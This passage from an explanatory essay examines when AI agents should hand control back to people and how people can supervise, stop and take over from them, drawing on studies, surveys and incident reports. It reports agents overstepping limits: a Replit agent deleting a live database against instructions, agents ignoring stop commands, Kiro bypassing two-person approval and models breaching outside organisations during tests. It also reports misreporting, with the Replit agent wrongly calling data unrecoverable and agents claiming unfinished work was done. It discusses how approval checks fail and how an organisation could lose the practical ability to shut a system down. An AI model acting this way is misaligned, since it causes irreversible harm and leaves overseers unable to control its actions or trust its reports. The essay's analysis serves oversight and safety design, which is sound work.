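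If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, the person can make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one side can safely make every decision if the other can share everything it has observed. They also show that deferring can sometimes be less worthwhile with limited communication than with none. A system that hands back control should therefore also pass on its evidence, which Flight 447's displays did poorly.

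There is some direct evidence that AI systems miss their own mistakes. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, cite two experiments from 2024. In one, outside feedback, some of it written by people, helped language models repair faulty code, and better feedback helped more. In the other, models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside help did not become more accurate. Both experiments used models that are now old. They also support the need for an independent check more strongly than the need for a human one, because outside feedback can come from a software test.

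Yan and colleagues also recount that in July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be recovered. Anyone who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. People need some evidence from outside a system to catch its errors.

Reports from 2026 of agents exceeding their authority strengthen the case for human checks. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. These reports don't establish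 how often agents exceed their authority, but they are a good reason for people to want the power to stop an agent that is confident it should continue.

They are weaker support for relying on the agent to hand back control. An agent that misunderstands the limits of its authority won't stop when it reaches them. Limits on the agent's access, approvals it can't skip and an off switch that someone else controls don't depend on the agent noticing its mistake. Yan and colleagues similarly call permissions and separate working environments the first line of defence, and propose human supervision for the decisions that remain.

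### When a supervisor should step in

Yan and colleagues mainly study how people should supervise AI agents on long projects. Their model, published in September 2026 and revised in November, covers when a person should take control, how much checking to do and when to let the agent resume.

It starts from the idea that errors come in clusters. A coding agent misreads a failed test and edits the wrong file, and the confusing result misleads it again. The model represents this with a *Hawkes process*, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In simplified form, the rate at time *t* is

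*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + the sum of *φ*(*t* − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>) over all earlier incidents,

where *μ* is now the background rate of incidents, *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the time of an earlier incident, and *φ* is its remaining influence, which fades with time.

In two archives, a model that took account of earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not. One archive contained 163 sessions of coding agents at work, 78 of which were kept for testing, and the other contained 950 runs of a benchmark. The evidence is preliminary, because the 78 test sessions contained only 52 errors, 23 of which followed an earlier error in the same session, and a previous test on 26 sessions was inconclusive. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are hard throughout, in which case stopping one error wouldn't prevent the next.

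They then used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, to train a supervisor in a simulated project. The supervisor's inputs included recent incidents but not the true risk. It chose how urgently to switch between human-directed and autonomous work, and how much effort to put into checking while the human was in charge. Its score rose with the quality of the project and fell with human work, instability and handovers.

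The trained supervisor scored −93.6 when the project began under AI control, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the project began under human control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the human in charge. Keeping the human in charge throughout produced the best final quality but had the highest operating cost.

The right amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. For projects that began under AI control, the human was in charge for 0.9 per cent of the time when errors were half as contagious as in the main simulation, and for 73.6 per cent when they were one and a half times as contagious. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 per cent of its original level cut the human's share of the time from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. An organisation would have to measure these quantities in its own work before using the model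 to set a policy.

The model also assumes a costly but reliable human supervisor, who doesn't lose skill while the AI works or need 40 seconds to settle after taking control. The supervisor learns of incidents at once, although Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays could let errors accumulate before a takeover. The supervisor sets only the rate of switching, so the exact moment of a switch is partly random. Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need an immediate override, which the model leaves out.

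Even so, the model suggests a partial answer to the self-assessment problem. The signal to take over comes from a record of incidents instead of the agent's confidence, so a confident agent that has just made several mistakes can still be made to give up control. But someone other than the agent has to notice and record those mistakes in time. In the coding archive, reviewers identified many of the errors only afterwards, sometimes using evidence that did not exist when the agent made them.

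## What the evidence means for AI agents that stop mid-task

A software agent that stops usually causes less trouble than an autopilot that disconnects. If a coding agent halts while editing a private copy of a program, the files stay as they are and the programmer can look at them later. But agents also work on live systems, which customers keep using after the agent has stopped. So an agent's task mostly determines how far the evidence from cockpits and cars applies to it.

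| | Airliner in cruise | Car on a motorway | Agent editing a private copy of code | Agent changing a live database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task hold still? | No | Only off the carriageway | Yes | Partly, because customers keep using it |
| How fast can harm grow? | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Slowly, mostly through delay | Seconds to hours |
| Can people restore an earlier state? | No | No | Usually, from saved versions | Only with intact backups, and not for effects outside the system |
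| How many does one person supervise? | One, shared with another pilot | One for a driver, many for robotaxi staff | One or several | One or several |
| Could the person do the task unaided? | Usually, with practice | Usually | If they understand the code | Perhaps, but slowly |

The takeover times measured in driving simulators hardly matter for the private copy, since nobody gets hurt if the programmer needs an hour to take over. But drivers took so long to settle because they had to work out what had been happening. A programmer taking over from an agent has to do the same, and the agent may have changed dozens of files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In the survey, 59 per cent rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely mentally demanding, a higher share than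 for any other supervision activity they were asked about.

Software's main advantage is that people can often undo what an agent has done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions the company's models took for customers through its public programming interface were irreversible. Anthropic reported this figure itself and used its own model to classify the actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones. Anthropic also judged each action separately, but a hundred small changes may be hard to undo together once other people have relied on them.

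### Failures of control and repair

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assembled the broadest collection of cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched two public repositories of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026, and checked 950 candidates against the original reports. They kept 695 in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots. A person took part at each step in 453 of the incidents, which they call low autonomy, and the agent led the work in the other 242.

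They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. Four kinds concern control, handoff and repair.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | People can see the failure, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
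| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or bring in a human, but does not regain control | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People cannot undo the action or obtain a remedy | 42 | 20 |

Software can do harm faster than a car. A coding agent doing routine work on a test system deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. Another agent began deleting a Meta employee's email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

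Nine in ten of the incidents with no time to intervene involved high autonomy, compared with about a third of the whole collection. We would expect this if agents do more between human checks. But these are publicised cases, so they can't show how often agents fail. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the difference may come from newer products rather than from autonomy.

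Few of the cases that Wang and colleagues describe are handbacks. Usually the agent carried on when it should have stopped, or after somebody had told it to stop. This doesn't show that handbacks from agents go well, because a stop that leaves an engineer with a night of repairs rarely makes the news. The repositories also don't record whether an agent paused for approval or how much it had done since a person was last involved, so nobody can use them to count failed handbacks.

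### Stopping an agent and taking over from it

Someone who regains control of an agent may want to stop it or take over its work. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished *interruption*, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from a takeover, in which the user takes control of, for example, the web browser the agent was using. An interface with only a stop button allows interruption but not takeover. The user may then have to find the half-finished work before doing anything about it.

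Even a stop button needs a rule for the action in progress. Feng and colleagues ask whether the agent should abort at once, finish the current step, or roll back what it has done. The answer depends on the step: an agent deleting email should abort, but one moving money between two accounts should not abort after withdrawing it from one and before depositing it in the other. Feng and colleagues analyse designs but don't test whether users can work them.

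Wang and colleagues argue that users mostly lack controls between letting an agent run and switching it off. A prohibition in an agent's instructions is a weak limit, as the Replit case showed. Access restrictions are stronger, but only if they apply to the agent. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's permissions, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

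Some agents require the user to watch while they work on sensitive pages, such as a bank's website. But users may become complacent or distracted, as Feng and colleagues warn and the BlueCruise crashes showed.

### A database move that stops halfway

Suppose a company takes bookings from a million customers and wants to move their records to a new database without taking its website offline. Its agent copies the records of 10,000 customers at a time, and after each batch it switches the website to the new database for those customers. It has finished 60 of the 100 batches when the connection drops during batch 61. While checking its work, it also finds that the old database stored times in local time, while the new one treats them as universal time, so moved bookings may show the wrong hour. The agent stops and messages the engineer on call.

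After the agent stops, customers keep making 1,200 bookings an hour. About 720 of those come from customers the agent has already moved to the new database, so those bookings exist only there. If the engineer restores the backup from before the move, she loses all of those bookings. The old database also keeps a log of changes until the move is complete. The log grows by 5 gigabytes an hour and the disk has 40 gigabytes free, so in eight hours the old database will stop accepting bookings.

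| What the engineer needs to know | In this case |
|---|---|
| Steps done | The agent has moved 600,000 customers, and the website uses the new database for them |
| Steps uncertain | Whether the agent copied any of batch 61, and whether the moved bookings show the right time |
| Changes she can reverse | Which database the website uses, provided she first copies the new bookings back |
| Changes she cannot reverse | Reminder emails that have gone out with the wrong time |
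| Time left | Eight hours until the disk is full, but less before a customer turns up at the wrong hour |

If the agent sends only "Time format problem. Continue?", she learns almost none of this. If she says yes, the agent may copy part of batch 61 twice and create duplicate bookings. If she says no, the company will still be running on two databases that hold different bookings. She would probably do better to suspend the reminder emails and free some disk space, which would give her time to investigate, but she can only think of that if she knows about the emails and the disk.

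She also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers said agents often reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken. A separate tool that counts the records in both databases would provide better evidence than the agent's summary. Yet only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

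### Raising doubts before the first change

If the agent had compared a few records before copying anything, it would have found the same problem with the times and asked the same question. Every customer would still be using the old database, with no misleading emails and no log filling the disk. The engineer could answer in ten minutes or next week, or cancel the move. By the earlier calculation, stopping at this point has almost no downside, so it is worth asking even somebody who makes a fair number of mistakes.

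This is the main reason for the common advice that an agent should raise its doubts before it starts. Users may also pay more attention then. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a particular action. These are the company's own figures, and the difference isn't a clear measure of attention, because most of the individual actions are probably harmless and a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, a user who objects to a plan changes the work while that is easy to do.

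Developers also seem to want agents to check in with them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent wanted this when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 per cent wanted it before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Some doubts can't arise until the work is under way. Checking beforehand couldn't have revealed that the connection would drop during batch 61. The company can prepare for such stops by reordering the steps. The agent could copy all the records while every customer stays on the old database, check the copy, and then switch everyone at once. If it stopped before the switch, the website would still work, and the engineer could throw the copy away. Many databases also support *transactions*, which apply a group of changes completely or not at all. With a transaction, batch 61 would be either fully copied or absent, and the engineer could find out which by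 looking up one record.

An agent that stops partway through such a job should normally reach a stable point first, as a working car should reach the hard shoulder. An exception is when the agent doubts whether it understands the situation at all. The Cruise taxi caused its worst harm while moving to a better place to stop. An agent that suspects it is connected to the wrong database shouldn't tidy up by making more changes to it. The engineer can settle much of this in advance by approving particular steps the agent may take to reach a stable point and requiring it to ask before taking any others.

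### How much one person can supervise

The best figures on how often agents stop to ask questions and how often people interrupt them are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and they conflict. The unit is the turn, which is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users about 9 per cent. It also reported that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

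*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, provides an independent check. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. The two studies covered different users and periods and may have counted questions differently. The developers in *SWE-chat* were also early adopters working on public projects, so neither study settles the typical rate.

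In the Stanford data, people made most of their corrections after the agent had finished. They objected to its work in about 46 per cent of their replies. Correcting the agent afterwards is usually fine for code that nobody has used yet, but it is too late for a deleted database.

Some questions from agents don't hand back control in a serious way. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35 per cent of the time, asked for missing passwords or access 12 per cent of the time, and sought approval before an action only 11 per cent of the time.

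AI agents still need people to step in during longer work. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are self-reported and come from unusually expert users.

One person may also be responsible for more agents than they started. Baumann and colleagues found that in 48 per cent of Claude Code sessions the agent delegated at least one task to another agent. If six agents each work for 20 minutes between questions and one person takes five minutes to answer each question, the queue formula used for the robotaxis gives a wait of ten minutes for each answer. This delay matters little if the agents are working on private copies of code, but a lot if they have stopped partway through changes to live systems.

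An agent would need some idea of this load to decide whether a question is worth asking. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared five widely used coding agents and found no public documentation that any of them uses a meaningful measure of how disruptive an interruption is. An agent without such a measure may treat a supervisor with ten questions waiting the same as one with none.

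Reviewing the finished work is also a burden. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Most said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The sample was not representative, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the same difficulty at Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the company's code. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the company now runs an automated reviewer on every proposed change.

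People who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care over an agent's actions. Among the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command, without looking closely. Those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions less carefully, so human approval may be least reliable as a check where agents have the most freedom.

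Anthropic tested human approval by showing 1,053 paid testers a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of such requests early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making that automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But these concerns don't easily explain the detailed numbers. The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so adding human approval of each command to the check would have raised the number stopped from 937 to only 943. The programmer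 Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve actions constantly doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent through.

Automating most approvals makes the remaining handbacks more important. If the check blocks Claude Code three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The user then has to do what the testers did badly, but may do it better because they have seen fewer prompts and a run of blocked actions suggests that something is wrong. It would help to show the user what the agent was trying to do and why the check blocked it, instead of just asking them to click "yes" again.

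### When nobody can run the service by hand

The engineer with the half-moved database could finish the job herself, given enough time, but some organisations no longer have staff who could do the same. Suppose an insurer receives 6,000 claims a day and its AI system settles them all. The insurer used to employ 150 people who each settled 40 a day, and it has kept ten of them. If a manager switches the system off, the ten can settle 400 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 5,600 a day and reaches 28,000 after five days. If the system can settle 7,000 a day once it restarts, it will need four weeks to catch up.

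The manager still has the power to stop the system but has strong reasons not to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to shut a system down, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common this is.

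The backlog that a stop would create changes which faults justify one. If the system began wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of claims, or 120 a day, switching it off would prevent those errors but delay 5,600 claims a day. The manager might reasonably leave it running and have her ten staff recheck the rejections. If it were sending customers' medical records to strangers, she should switch it off despite the backlog. But some faults will fall between these two, and she may now tolerate ones that would have led her to stop the system when 150 people could take over its work.

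It is sometimes possible to stop only part of the system. The insurer could let it keep approving small claims but stop it from rejecting any. The insurer could also reserve its staff for urgent claims, such as those from people whose homes have flooded. Both arrangements require a system whose parts the insurer can switch off separately.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. The fallback should not have the same fault as the system it replaces. An older version of the same model may make the same mistakes, while a simple set of written rules would settle fewer claims but probably fail in different ways. The studies of pilots suggest that expertise needs practice. In a survey of programmers by Wu and colleagues, 51 per cent said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem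 deeply or practise a skill.

The insurer could test all this by switching the system off for one planned day. The system would clear the backlog in less than a week, and the insurer would learn which claims cannot wait and whether its remaining staff can still settle claims. If the insurer can't manage a day without the system, it will be under great pressure not to stop the system in an emergency, and it should hire or retrain people before it gives the system more work.
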